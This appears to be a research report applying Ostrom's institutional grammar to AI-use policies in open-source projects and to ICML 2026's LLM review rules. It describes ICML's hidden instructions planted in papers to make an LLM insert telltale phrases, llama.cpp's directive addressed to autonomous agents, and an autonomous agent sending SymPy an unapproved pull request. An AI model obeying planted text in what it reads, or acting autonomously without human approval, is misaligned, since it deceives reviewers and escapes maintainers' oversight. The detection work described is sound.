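In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), Crawford and Ostrom proposed a syntax for describing rules, which became known as the institutional grammar. It divides a rule into five elements: the attribute (who the rule applies to), the deontic (must, must not or may), the aim, the conditions and the "or else" (the sanction).

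A statement with all five components is a rule. Without the "or else" it is a norm, and without the deontic as well it is a shared strategy. Watkins and Westphal (2015) classify Ostrom's own examples this way in *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements*. Villagers who must keep their animals out of the irrigation channels or pay a fine are under a rule. Office workers who must clean the microwave after using it are under a norm. When a phone call drops and the person who placed it calls back, the two callers are following a shared strategy.

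The table below applies the grammar to two disclosure clauses quoted by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*. One comes from Deno, a program for running JavaScript, and the other from Meilisearch, a search engine. Their study does not include this parsing.

| Component | Deno | Meilisearch |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Any contributor | Any contributor |
| Deontic | Must | Must |
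| Aim | Disclose the use of AI | Disclose the use of AI |
| Conditions | If AI tools helped to write the contribution; in the pull request description | If the contributor used generative AI tools; no place specified |
| Or else | The project rejects the pull request if it suspects undisclosed use | None |

Deno's clause is therefore a rule and Meilisearch's is a norm, although both use equally firm language. By Ostrom's strict test, even Deno's clause is a weak rule. Watkins and Westphal explain that an "or else" must come from a collective decision, be backed by a further rule or norm, and come with some provision for monitoring. Deno's clause doesn't specify who must look for undisclosed AI use or what counts as grounds for suspicion. The developers of rqlite, a database, reserve even more discretion. A pull request that looks like slop "may be closed without comment", so a maintainer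 can also leave it open.

Ostrom models a norm as an internal cost, $\delta$, which stands for the guilt or shame of breaking it. The reluctance $h$ in the submission game is a cost of this kind. Suppose, as an extension of her model, that a contributor gains $g$ by hiding AI use. A norm prevents this only if $\delta > g$. A rule also works through the chance of detection, $q$, and the loss from the sanction, $s$, so it succeeds if

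$$\delta + qs > g$$

If a contributor feels no guilt, gains 1 by hiding AI use and would lose 5 if caught, they will disclose it only if the chance of detection is above 20 per cent. If maintainers can rarely detect AI use, Deno's rule may deter little more than Meilisearch's norm does.

Ostrom adds that a norm without enforcement needs a fairly stable community, whose members learn the norm and know that others have learned it too. People who send a project one pull request and never return are unlikely to form such a community. But norms can be strong where people work together. Watkins and Westphal interviewed 76 people who make decisions about restoring woodland around Chicago, and found that norms were prevalent and particularly meaningful in guiding those decisions.

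A sanction missing from one clause may also appear elsewhere in the document. Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues, who first applied the grammar to legislation, coded two American laws and found mostly norms. Watkins and Westphal attribute this to the team's decision to code a sanction only where the text stated it explicitly. In Matplotlib's contributing guide, the clause that lists agents' direct interaction with the project as unacceptable states no penalty, but a separate passage warns that the maintainers may ban or report people who harm the project through irresponsible use of AI. An analyst who codes the clause alone would classify the prohibition as a norm, but reading the two passages together makes it a rule.

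Researchers have begun to apply a simplified form of the grammar to open-source documents. *Governance in Practice* (2026) codes documents about project roles by scope, privileges, obligations, and criteria for promotion or demotion. These categories correspond to the grammar's first four components but omit the sanction, so they can't be used to distinguish rules from norms. The largest studies of AI policies use their own categories.

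### 281 policies in popular projects

Hora and colleagues searched the 2,000 most-starred active GitHub repositories that met their criteria. They looked for dedicated AI policy files, for AI-related terms in contribution guidelines, and for the word "policy" in the files that instruct coding agents. After removing false matches by hand, they had policies from 245 repositories. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281.

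The three researchers divided the policies among themselves and classified each on six dimensions: code contributions, communication, issues and security reports, disclosure, accountability, and human involvement. To check consistency, two of them independently classified 30 policies and agreed on 162 of the 180 labels, or 90 per cent. Two people assigning labels at random, in the same proportions as the whole set, would agree about half the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is roughly 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is still good.

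Of the 281 policies, 83.3 per cent permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9 per cent forbid it. Permission usually comes with conditions. The policies require a high level of human involvement in 67.3 per cent of cases, require disclosure in 48.8 per cent, and make the human contributor accountable in 43.4 per cent. "High" involvement covers anything from reviewing the output to being able to explain it, so projects in this group may ask for different amounts of work.

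The policies are stricter about what contributors write to people. Only 119 cover communication, such as comments and replies to reviewers, but 78 of these forbid using AI for it. The fewest policies, 88, cover issues and security reports, which overloaded curl and the Linux security list. These policies are almost evenly split between allowing and forbidding AI.

Projects that require contributors to disclose AI use differ on the form of disclosure. Policies that specify a place usually name the pull request description (68 mentions) or the commit message (28). Projects may ask contributors to describe how they used AI, name the tool, or state the extent of its use or the model version. Kafka, a data-streaming system, accepts a "Co-Authored-By" line naming the AI tool. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, forbids that line and requires "Assisted-by" instead. The maintainers of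 Requests, a Python library, tell contributors to remove AI co-author tags.

The conditions can be just as unclear. Some projects require disclosure only when AI wrote a "significant" part of the work. Few set a threshold, but the developers of Godot, a game engine, presume that a change of under 15 lines is trivial.

Hora and colleagues also recorded 188 countermeasures against slop, which they sorted into ten kinds:

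| Countermeasure | Count | Share of the 188 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | 48.4% |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | 20.8% |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% |
| Restrict new or external users | 9 | 4.8% |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | 3.2% |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | 2.1% |
| Label the pull request | 4 | 2.1% |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
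| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Denounce the user publicly | 3 | 1.6% |

The shares are percentages of all countermeasures rather than of policies. Even the most common countermeasure appears in at most 91 of the 281 policies, about a third. Closing, banning and denouncing appear 133 times in total, so at least 148 policies list none of the three as a sanction for slop. Many of the requirements in those policies are therefore probably norms, although a clause like Deno's can carry a sanction for concealment unrelated to slop. The study doesn't report which disclosure requirements carry a sanction, but its dataset is public, so someone could find out by applying the full grammar.

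Instructions for agents are unusual because they change the attribute, the actor to whom a rule applies. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, directly tell any fully autonomous agent not to contribute and to remove the project from its list of targets. Such an instruction can work even if the operator never reads the policy, but only if the agent reads the file and obeys it.

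These percentages describe popular projects that have written a policy. The median repository with a policy has 27,200 stars and 328 contributors, so it is much larger than a project run by a handful of volunteers. The search found no policy in about seven in eight of the 2,000 repositories. Their maintainers may have no rule, an unwritten one, or one written without the search terms. For some projects, including curl, Robles and German found the most important statements in blog posts or public comments rather than in project files.

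How permissive open source appears also depends on which projects are sampled and how their policies are coded. Robles and German combined the 118 policies from *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, an earlier search of 1,000 popular repositories, with a list of 106 projects curated by volunteers. In the volunteers' list, 36 per cent of projects prohibit AI. The earlier study found that 78 per cent of its 118 policies allow AI, but Robles and German, who separate permission from regulation, put the figure at 69 per cent for the same policies.

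Coders can also overlook the deontic. The earlier study cites Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications, as an example of required disclosure, but the clause it quotes begins "We encourage disclosure". Coding the deontic separately would have prevented this error.

### Scores for six organisations

Percentages show whether policies cover a subject, but not how demanding their provisions are. Manita and Amari try to measure this for six organisations: SymPy, LLVM, matplotlib, the cloud-software foundation OpenInfra, the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation. They score each policy from 0 to 5 on six dimensions. A 0 means the subject is absent, 1 means the policy acknowledges it, 2 means it makes a recommendation and 3 means it has a mandatory provision. For a 4, the mandatory provision must explicitly address autonomous agents, and for a 5 there must also be a means of verification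 or enforcement. The totals in the last column are sums of the scores in their grid.

| Dimension | SymPy | LLVM | matplotlib | OpenInfra | Apache | Linux Foundation | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Responsibility | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| Human oversight | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Licensing | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
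| Enforcement | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Maintainer workload | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Policy total out of 30** | 12 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 7 | |

Manita and Amari don't treat the totals as a simple ranking from weak to strong. Apache and the Linux Foundation are mainly concerned with legal liability, while SymPy and matplotlib are mainly concerned with the burden of review. Adding the dimensions together penalises a foundation for leaving oversight to its member projects.

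The scores also don't follow the scale consistently. Apache, OpenInfra and the Linux Foundation each receive a 4 for licensing, which should mean that their licensing provisions explicitly address autonomous agents. But Manita and Amari report that only LLVM and matplotlib do so. Capping each OpenInfra score at 3 for this reason would lower its total from 18 to 14. LLVM receives a 5 for oversight because, according to Manita and Amari, contributors must answer reviewers' questions without consulting the AI. The passage they quote is milder: contributors "should be able to answer questions about their work during review".

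Manita and Amari scored only six organisations, on a scale they designed, so differences of a few points mean little. They recommend that independent coders repeat the scoring before anyone treats it as stable. Some comparisons do not depend on the scores. In 2023, for example, Apache recommended a "Generated-by" label for AI contributions, and OpenInfra later adopted it and made it mandatory. In the grammar's terms, the aim stayed the same and the deontic changed from "should" to "must".

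The low score for workload also seems robust, because it would still be the lowest by a wide margin if the inconsistent scores were corrected. None of the six policies includes a rate limit, cooling-off period, automated triage or cap on volume. Manita and Amari don't count matplotlib's readiness to reject low-value contributions, which saves reviewers some time, though someone still has to look at each contribution first. In the larger sample, 21 of the 188 countermeasures (11 per cent) restrict the flow of contributions, by limiting new users, requiring prior approval, setting caps or closing the project to outside contributions.

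### The reasons projects give

Projects often cite reviewer workload as the reason for having an AI policy, even when they have few rules governing it. Robles and German examined the reasons given by 42 projects that prohibit AI contributions and 34 that regulate them. Maintainer burden was cited by 34 of the projects that prohibit AI contributions and 30 of those that regulate them, or 84 per cent overall.

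The two groups differ more on their other reasons. Among projects that prohibit AI, 33 cite code quality, 24 copyright or licensing, 15 the difficulty of certifying authorship, 15 community trust, and 14 contributors' learning. Eight raise ethical objections such as exploited labour or energy use, and three cite security. All 34 projects that regulate AI cite both code quality and the need for contributors to understand their work. Fourteen of them want to keep communication between humans, 12 mention learning, and nine mention copyright. Robles and German conclude that regulation isn't a milder form of prohibition, because these projects accept AI provided someone understands the result and takes responsibility for it.

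They also assign each project that bans AI a main motive: quality for 18, legal uncertainty for 16 and ethics for eight. Better models or clearer copyright law might persuade some projects in the first two groups to lift their bans, but probably not those with ethical objections. Projects that simply permit AI gave no reasons, so we can't tell from this evidence whether they avoid the same problems or tolerate them.

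Robles and German build a framework of 12 concerns and 12 principles from the policies and earlier research. It is meant to help projects write policies, and parts of it go beyond the policies it draws on. Five principles concern the project as a whole, such as its right to set its own boundaries and its duty not to exclude people who need AI to take part. Another five apply to contributors, who must not shift an unreasonable amount of checking or maintenance work onto others. The last two require maintainers to stay accountable for their decisions and to judge contributions themselves, even if AI helps with triage.

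Existing policies differ considerably from this framework. The framework recommends treating different kinds of contribution differently, because maintainers can check a bug fix against the bug, while a new feature requires a judgement about design. Only one of the 209 projects, the database DuckDB, explicitly distinguishes the two. The framework also recommends protecting newcomers' path to becoming maintainers, but only 17 projects distinguish new contributors from regular ones. Robles and German consider disclosure useful but insufficient, since someone can truthfully disclose that an agent wrote the code and still not understand it.

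### The provisions by rule type

The table below sorts the main provisions that Hora and colleagues counted into Ostrom's seven types of rules. The sorting is this report's, not a finding of the study. The table counts policies and countermeasures separately, and a policy can appear in several rows.

| Rule type | Provisions | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Whether contributors may use AI for code; how far they must review, understand and test it | 276 policies on code; 198 on human involvement |
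| Information | Whether contributors must disclose AI use; whether AI may write comments or reports; labels | 150 policies on disclosure; 119 on communication; 88 on issues and security; 4 countermeasures |
| Payoff | Closing pull requests, banning users, denouncing them | 133 countermeasures |
| Position | Making the human contributor accountable | 122 policies |
| Boundary | Excluding autonomous agents, restricting new or outside users, closing the project to outside pull requests | 42 countermeasures |
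| Aggregation | Requiring the team's approval before a pull request | 6 countermeasures |
| Scope | Limiting how many pull requests a contributor has open | 3 countermeasures |

Choice and information rules are the most common, and aggregation and scope rules the least. Several entries could be classified differently, but aggregation and scope rules would still be the least common. A ban removes someone from the position of contributor, so it is also a boundary rule, and moving all 39 bans would nearly double the boundary row. The limit on open pull requests could also count as a choice rule, as with Kilo Code's, which would leave the scope row empty. The accountability clauses are hard to classify because many are what the *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* calls constitutive statements, which define part of the setting, such as who counts as the author, instead of requiring anyone to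 act.

The common types of rule mostly regulate each contribution separately, and few provisions limit the number of contributions. A contributor can disclose the use of AI, understand every line and take full responsibility, and still add one more pull request to a queue that is already too long. The written policies therefore leave much of the aggregation problem unsolved, even though most projects that explain their policies are worried about it.

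But the table may undercount the types at the bottom. A maintainer can use GitHub's settings to cap open pull requests or exclude outsiders without mentioning it in the AI policy. The requirement that a maintainer approve each change, an aggregation rule, is usually older than AI policies and may be written in another document or not at all. The counts also weight all clauses equally, whether maintainers apply them every day or everyone ignores them. Hora and colleagues leave open whether contributors and maintainers follow the policies at all.

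## How the rules people follow differ from the written ones

An AI policy affects a project only if contributors know about it or maintainers act on it, so the IAD framework starts from rules-in-use instead of written rules. Ostrom also calls these working rules, and defines them as the rules people would refer to if fellow participants asked them to justify their actions. A written rule can meet this definition, as when a maintainer closes a pull request and cites the contributing guide. But practice often differs from the written rule. If police ignore drivers who go slightly over the speed limit, drivers follow a higher limit than the one posted.

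In *Crafting analytical tools to study institutional change*, Ostrom and Basurto (2011) describe what can happen when outsiders overlook the rules people actually follow. Rice farmers in Bali shared water under religious rules that priests enforced. Officials and engineers took these rules for superstition, and experts tried to teach the farmers a modern system with three crops a year. Disastrous pest outbreaks followed, because the old schedule had both coordinated the water and kept pests from spreading. The experts had to reverse course.

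### How researchers find rules-in-use

Rules-in-use are harder to study than written rules, and Cole (2017), in *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, considers them an underdeveloped part of the framework, especially in their relation to formal law. Ostrom warns that questionnaires don't give reliable answers about them, because people who have followed a rule for years may not think of it as a rule and so don't mention it. Researchers in the International Forestry Resources and Institutions programme, which compares forest sites in many countries, therefore hold several conversations with the users of each forest. They learn to ask about particular situations without making anyone feel threatened, and they discuss the answers among themselves before coding them.

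Watching people shows what they do but not always why. If nobody in a software project has more than three pull requests open, there may be a rule against it, or nobody may want to open more. People's explanations can help separate the two. "You must not" suggests a norm or a rule, while "it's quicker this way" suggests a strategy.

Newcomers make unwritten rules easier to see because they haven't learned them yet. In a hypothetical example from Ostrom and Basurto, settlers move into an irrigated area and take water without knowing the local norm about who may use it. The farmers respond by turning the norm into a rule. By extension, a researcher can ask a project's maintainers what undocumented things newcomers have to learn, or read the corrections that first-time contributors receive.

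Sanctions are the most direct evidence that people enforce a rule. Ostrom's questions for field researchers include who punishes breaches, how severely and how reliably. But if nobody is punished, either everyone is complying or nobody is checking. Finding out which requires a systematic search for breaches, like the one the organisers of a large academic conference carried out in 2026.

### Reviewers who agreed not to use AI

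*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) set out two policies for peer review at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Policy A prohibited any use of large language models (LLMs). Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or write the review.

The organisers offered both a complete ban and a permissive policy because past reviewers disagreed. They had contacted 500 people for a survey, and only 74 replied. About 40 per cent of those strongly preferred the ban and about 30 per cent the permissive policy. The organisers also asked about likely compliance with a ban, and concluded that violations would be "non-negligible, but not rampant". They warned that people may have given the more respectable answer.

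Everyone assigned to Policy A had either chosen it or accepted either policy, so nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to review under Policy A. Some may have accepted Policy A without preferring it, because authors who wanted their own paper reviewed without LLMs had to be willing to review that way themselves.

To check compliance, the organisers hid instructions in each paper for an LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under Policy A, about 1 per cent of all reviews at the conference. A flag shows that the reviewer used an LLM at some point, and the organisers make no claim about the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions.

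The organisers deleted the 795 flagged reviews. Each submission had one author designated as a reviewer, and the organisers rejected the submission if that person had written a flagged review. They rejected 497 papers this way, about 2 per cent of all submissions, so co-authors who had kept the rules could also lose a paper. Fifty-one reviewers had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews, and the organisers removed them and deleted all their reviews. The other 455 had at least as many unflagged reviews as flagged ones. They may have turned to an LLM only when short of time, or the check may have missed some of their reviews.

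Enforcement used up reviewer attention too. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, and the organisers warned that other papers might need new reviewers.

A reviewer who didn't use an LLM was very unlikely to trigger the check. The organisers drew each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. Suppose, for illustration, that a human-written review happens to contain 20 phrases from the list. The chance that both of the paper's phrases are among them is

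$$\frac{20}{170{,}000} \times \frac{19}{169{,}999} \approx \frac{1}{76{,}000{,}000}$$

The conference had roughly 80,000 reviews, since 795 was about 1 per cent of the total. Even if people had written every review without an LLM, the expected number of false matches would be about 0.001.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that software that looks for typical AI wording may repeatedly accuse someone who naturally writes that way. A check based on a random draw avoids this problem because a reviewer's natural style doesn't make a match more likely. A person also inspected every flagged review, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

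The 795 reviews are a minimum, because the check certainly missed some violations. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden text more than 80 per cent of the time, but not always. The check was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues think it may have caught only the most careless uses.

Nor is 1 per cent the violation rate under Policy A, because the total also includes reviews under Policy B, which allowed some LLM use. If $a$ is the share of all reviews written under Policy A, and $d$ is the share of violations that the check caught, the true rate under Policy A is

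$$v = \frac{0.01}{a \times d}$$

If half the reviews were under Policy A and the check caught 80 per cent of violations, the violation rate was 2.5 per cent. If a quarter were under Policy A and the check caught 40 per cent, it was 10 per cent. These shares are invented because Agarwal and colleagues report neither. The 80 per cent in their tests measures how often models followed the hidden text, not how often the check caught reviewers who used an LLM in any way. The case proves that hundreds of people broke a rule they had explicitly accepted, but not how rare this was.

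### Informal rules in developers' discussions

ICML's organisers could run this check because every paper passed through their system. To learn about rules inside companies and small teams, researchers depend more on what people say. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, coded 1,154 posts from 15 discussions on Reddit and Hacker News, which they collected in September 2025. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, assigned the labels under their direction. One author then checked every label and changed 234.

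Many posts describe informal rules. The statement "It's not AI's code, it's my code" met with wide agreement, and means that whoever submits a change is responsible for it. As stated, this is only a norm, but a limit of 500 lines per pull request carries a sanction, because reviewers refuse to look at anything longer. Other teams ask people to review their own changes before a colleague does, or to explain the code in a live walkthrough. One reviewer refused to approve a contributor's code after asking whether they knew what it did and learning that they didn't. That refusal is better evidence of a rule-in-use than the slogan, because someone was sanctioned for breaking the rule.

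The size limit also protects reviewers' time more directly than most written AI policies do. But it doesn't limit how much a contributor can submit in total, since they can divide a long change into several short ones.

Reviewers' grievances help explain these rules. One team of six received 30 pull requests a day. Some reviewers felt they were the first people to look at the code, or that contributors were using them to work out the next prompt. Others suspected AI use but couldn't prove it. The most common topic, in 256 of the 978 labeled posts, was the forces that encourage slop, such as GitHub's public record of each person's contributions and cost-cutting by employers.

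These counts don't show how common the complaints are among developers. Baltes and colleagues searched for the exact phrase "AI slop", which people are unlikely to use about AI output they like. They also excluded one thread because it was about using AI successfully and didn't treat slop as a problem. The study is good evidence that developers recognise these informal rules, but weaker evidence that teams follow them, because the posters were describing their own workplaces to strangers who couldn't check their accounts.

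### Four gaps between text and practice

People may not follow a written rule because they don't know it, because nobody enforces it, because nobody can tell whether they followed it, or because they follow an informal rule instead. This list is based on Ostrom's ideas but is not her own. Separating the causes is useful because each needs a different remedy, and the number of violations does not show which cause is responsible. Publicising a rule, for example, does nothing about people who already know it and expect no penalty.

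Ignorance of a rule is hard to document because anyone caught breaking the rule has a reason to claim they didn't know about it. Ostrom and Basurto note that people can lose track when there are very many rules, and that "forgetting" may sometimes be a deliberate strategy. Agarwal and colleagues expected that the main difficulty with ICML's Policy B would be explaining which uses it allowed, though this is a prediction rather than a documented case of confusion. A reviewer could ask an LLM to polish a paragraph, for instance, but not to suggest an outline. Ignorance is much less likely to explain the violations of Policy A, a complete ban that the reviewers had agreed to.

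One poster on SymPy's mailing list complained that contributors were deleting the AI section from their pull requests. This is probably a case of a rule that contributors know about but maintainers don't reliably enforce. Someone who deletes a question has presumably seen it, and maintainers can easily notice that it is missing. If maintainers review the pull request anyway, contributors learn that answering is optional. The complaint doesn't establish how often this happens. Ostrom and Basurto list non-enforcement among the processes that can slowly erode rules until new practices replace them.

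Other rules can't be monitored, even by willing enforcers. Under Policy B, reviewers could use only LLM services that don't train on the papers and that limit how long they keep them. Agarwal and colleagues concede that this is "not realistically enforceable" and say they trust reviewers to comply, just as they have always trusted them to keep reviews confidential. Policy B also allowed LLMs for polishing, which made its other rules harder to monitor because signs of AI-written text no longer prove a violation.

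Disclosure rules in software projects have the same weakness. Nobody can verify that contributors have disclosed all their AI use, as Baltes and colleagues point out in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*. They recommend that projects require the same evidence from contributors whether or not they declare AI use. For a bug fix, this could include a test that fails on the old code. Reviewers can check such evidence without knowing what happened on the contributor's computer.

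ICLR's organisers, who run another machine-learning conference, kept a disclosure rule in 2026 but relied on visible faults to enforce it. They used detection software only to pick out papers and reviews for closer inspection. Because such software can be wrong, they said they would act against a paper only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as invented references. An author who used an LLM carefully without disclosing it would probably escape punishment.

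It is harder to find a clear case of an informal rule replacing a written AI rule, as the speed that police tolerate replaces the posted limit. The 500-line limit is informal, but it may have only filled a gap in the written rules. There is better evidence of informal rules becoming written ones. Some organisations in the discussion study had formally adopted the principle that whoever submits a pull request always remains responsible for it, and Baltes and colleagues recommend that other projects do the same.

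### What delegation adds

When people delegate, the person who agreed to a rule may not be the one who performs the act it governs. For example, a reviewer who has accepted a ban on LLMs might open a paper in a program that summarises it automatically. The reviewer has broken the ban without deciding to, and may never find out.

Responsibility is even harder to trace when both sides delegate. The software industry analyst firm RedMonk describes a case at tldraw, a drawing tool, where a developer named Ruiz used AI scripts to turn hasty notes into issues. Some of these issues were so poor that he would close them. Meanwhile, contributors were giving the same issues to their own AI tools, which produced some of the worst pull requests he received. Even if tldraw had required every issue to describe a real problem and every pull request to address an issue, contributors might have followed the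 rule for pull requests and still sent him useless code. The project now automatically closes all pull requests from outsiders.

Delegation also makes it harder to discover working rules by asking people to justify what they did. A contributor may not know what the agent did, and the agent's justification is poor evidence because a language model can write a plausible one for almost any act. A researcher would probably learn more by asking the contributor what they told the agent to do and what they checked afterwards.

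Delegating work to AI may leave no trace in the finished code, since code pasted from a chat assistant in a browser can look the same as code that someone typed. Yet coding agents sometimes leave a better record than people do. Baltes and colleagues describe a tool called Entire CLI, which saves the log of each agent session in the project's repository and links it to the resulting change. A researcher could use such a log to see what the contributor asked for, which an interview might not reliably reveal. But contributors who let a project keep their logs may be more careful than those who don't, so relying on these logs could make compliance look better than it is.

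## Which level makes the rules, and how long it takes

The response to a rule that has stopped working depends on who has the authority to replace it. Ostrom distinguishes three levels of choice. At the operational level, people act within the existing rules, as when a contributor opens a pull request and a maintainer closes it. At the collective-choice level, they make the rules for those actions, for example by adopting an AI policy. At the constitutional level, they decide who makes such rules and how, for example by giving an elected council final authority. The levels are kinds of decisions rather than groups of people, so the sole maintainer of a small project may act at all three in one afternoon.

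Decisions at each level limit what people can change at the level below. A maintainer who dislikes an AI policy can apply it, ignore it or try to get it changed, but can't change it by closing pull requests differently. Ostrom expects rules at higher levels to change more slowly, because changing them usually takes more people and more effort. Slow change helps people plan. A contributor about to work for a month on a feature wants the conditions for accepting it to be the same at the end of the month. The drawback is that the technology may change before the rule does.

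The table below puts dated events from four software projects in order. The levels in the last column are an application of Ostrom's scheme.

| Date | Event | Level |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | LLVM accepts a new system of government with an elected council | Constitutional |
| 18 July 2025 | An LLVM developer writes the first draft of a new AI policy | Collective choice |
| 26 October 2025 | A SymPy developer opens a discussion of poor AI pull requests | Collective choice |
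| January 2026 | SymPy's first draft appears on the 14th; LLVM adopts its policy between the 13th and the 21st; curl announces the end of its payments | Collective choice |
| 12 February 2026 | An autonomous agent sends SymPy a pull request | Operational |
| 13 February 2026 | A contributor proposes a rule on agents to SymPy | Collective choice |
| 5 March 2026 | LLVM's developers finish work on recording an exception for one bot | Collective choice |
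| 9 March 2026 | SymPy's proposed rule on agents ends without adoption | Collective choice |
| April 2026 | Good AI-assisted reports overload curl | Operational |
| 17 May 2026 | Torvalds describes a flood of duplicate reports to the Linux security list | Operational |

### LLVM at three levels

LLVM's records let researchers compare the levels within one community. Bieneman (2024), in *LLVM Project Governance*, describes a constitutional change that took about a year. Its supporters announced the reform at a developers' meeting in 2023, revised it in response to many comments, and won acceptance in October 2024. According to *[RFC] LLVM Project Governance* (2024), five elected area teams help developers reach decisions, and a project council oversees the teams and decides only as a last resort. Under LLVM's *Project Governance*, the council can dissolve a team only with a majority of its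 own members and the consent of that team's chair.

LLVM's AI policy took about six months. Reid Kleckner's first patch is dated 18 July 2025 (Kleckner 2026, *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy*). LLVM already had some policy on AI, but one developer said it wasn't working as well as hoped. In the first discussion of his draft, *LLVM AI tool policy: start small, no slop*, Kleckner suggested that newcomers keep their first changes below 150 added lines, a number he called "completely arbitrary". One participant wanted to ban AI altogether. Another thought it was too early to argue about wording because the community hadn't agreed on a direction.

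Kleckner dropped the line limit and started a second discussion, *LLVM AI tool policy: human in the loop*. The new draft required contributors to review AI output themselves and answer questions about it. A participant asked for a formal way to get exceptions. Others replied that the discussion had already lasted months and that a later proposal could always override the policy. On 13 January 2026, Kleckner reported positive feedback from the council and didn't want to edit the draft much further. By 21 January, the developer news site DevClass was describing the policy as new.

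The council decided without waiting for everyone to agree. Alex, who announced the decision on its behalf in *LLVM AI tool policy*, cited broad support and sufficient effort to address opposing views. A community without such a body can keep arguing because nobody has the authority to end the argument. The 2024 constitutional reform probably helped LLVM settle its 2026 AI policy faster, although there is no way to know how long it would have taken otherwise.

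The LLVM Project Council made the first exception in *AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot*. It allowed a bot to open pull requests that repair some of the project's build files, because people would review each one and take responsibility for it, and added that the decision set no precedent. Kleckner (2026) closed the pull request recording the exception, *Add exception to AI tool policy for Bazel build fixer*, on 5 March, less than two months after the policy's adoption, and the policy now lists the exception.

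This order fits Ostrom's expectation that higher levels change more slowly, but it is a weak test because redesigning a project's government is also a bigger job than making an exception for one bot. The difference in speed may be due to the size of the change as well as the level at which it was made.

LLVM's developers also disagreed about how long a rule should last. Kleckner wanted a policy that would remain useful whether language models stayed bad or improved. One participant preferred to write rules for the AI of late 2025 and change them later. Another suggested requiring people to write their own pull request descriptions, which they saw as a fair exchange for a reviewer's time however good the models became. The adopted policy strongly recommends this but doesn't require it. A rule that doesn't depend on what models can do needs fewer revisions, which matters most to a community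 that revises its rules slowly. But someone determined to have AI write the description still can, and this will be harder to notice as models improve.

### SymPy and the projects that borrowed its policy

SymPy made its policy faster than LLVM but left a larger gap. Manita and Amari trace the policy to a mailing-list discussion that Oscar Benjamin opened on 26 October 2025. Jason Moore produced a draft 80 days later, and SymPy adopted it within a few weeks. The policy had no rule for autonomous agents, the gap that crabby-rathbun later exposed. LLVM's longer process produced an explicit ban on agents acting without human approval, weeks before crabby-rathbun appeared. Two projects are too few to establish that slower rule-making is more thorough.

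Manita proposed adding agents to SymPy's policy the day after crabby-rathbun's pull request. Someone closed the proposal 24 days later without merging it, and the related issue was still open on 7 May. Manita and Amari consider the gap unresolved, but the closure doesn't necessarily show slowness, since SymPy's maintainers may have thought that a policy requiring a responsible person already excluded an agent without one. On 30 June, in Ernest and Moore's *AI-assisted SymPy audit* (2026), Moore was still relying on the existing policy. He told someone with a batch of AI-discovered bugs that SymPy accepts reports however people find the bugs, but expects a human to do the communicating.

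Benjamin's larger problem was with SymPy's whole way of working, which a clause on agents would not have fixed. He raised it in *GSoC Discussion on how to handle PR generated by AI and spam*, a thread about applicants to Google Summer of Code, a programme that brings newcomers into open-source projects. He wrote that letting anyone open a pull request for anything, while maintainers try to review them all, had been unsustainable "for a long time". Replacing that arrangement affects every contributor, so it is much harder to agree on than one more paragraph in a policy.

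SciPy, a library for scientific computing, saved time by copying SymPy's policy. An earlier SciPy discussion, *A policy on generative AI assisted contributions*, got stuck on basic questions such as copyright and whether to allow AI-generated code at all. About a week after SymPy approved its policy, j-bowhay, in *Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy*, suggested adopting the text with light edits to avoid a long argument about details. Maintainers could then cite the policy when they closed a pull request, instead of writing a new explanation each time. The NumPy steering council later proposed pointing NumPy contributors to SciPy's policy.

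Copying makes collective choice faster because people only have to decide whether an existing text is good enough. It can also spread a mistake from one project to the next. In this case SciPy's developers improved on the original, and their version contains the ban on autonomous submission that SymPy didn't adopt.

The discussion at SciPy also continued after a policy was adopted. A few months later, Jake's *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI* suggested requiring first-time contributors to write their own code. Another maintainer objected that some valuable contributors, such as people who package SciPy for an operating system, send only a single change that fixes a real problem. Someone else pointed out that contributors who read guidelines had never been the problem.

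### When the problem changes after the rule

Baltes and colleagues say curl ended its payments in January 2026, while Manita and Amari give 1 February. Most likely, the maintainers announced the decision in January and it took effect in February. Ending the payments was a simpler decision than adopting an AI policy because it required no agreement about what counts as acceptable AI use, and the maintainers could make it without anyone else's cooperation.

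The decision still didn't relieve the maintainers for long. Within about three months, they were overloaded with accurate reports instead. Refusing to pay for false reports couldn't solve this problem, because the maintainers can hardly refuse to hear about real vulnerabilities.

The Linux security list had a similar problem in May, when the duplicate reports often described bugs that developers had fixed weeks earlier, according to Baltes and colleagues. Linux developers control the rules of their list, but not which tools hundreds of researchers run or when. Faster rule-making would help only if a rule for the list could change that behaviour, for instance by making researchers test the newest kernel first.

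### Wikipedia's language editions

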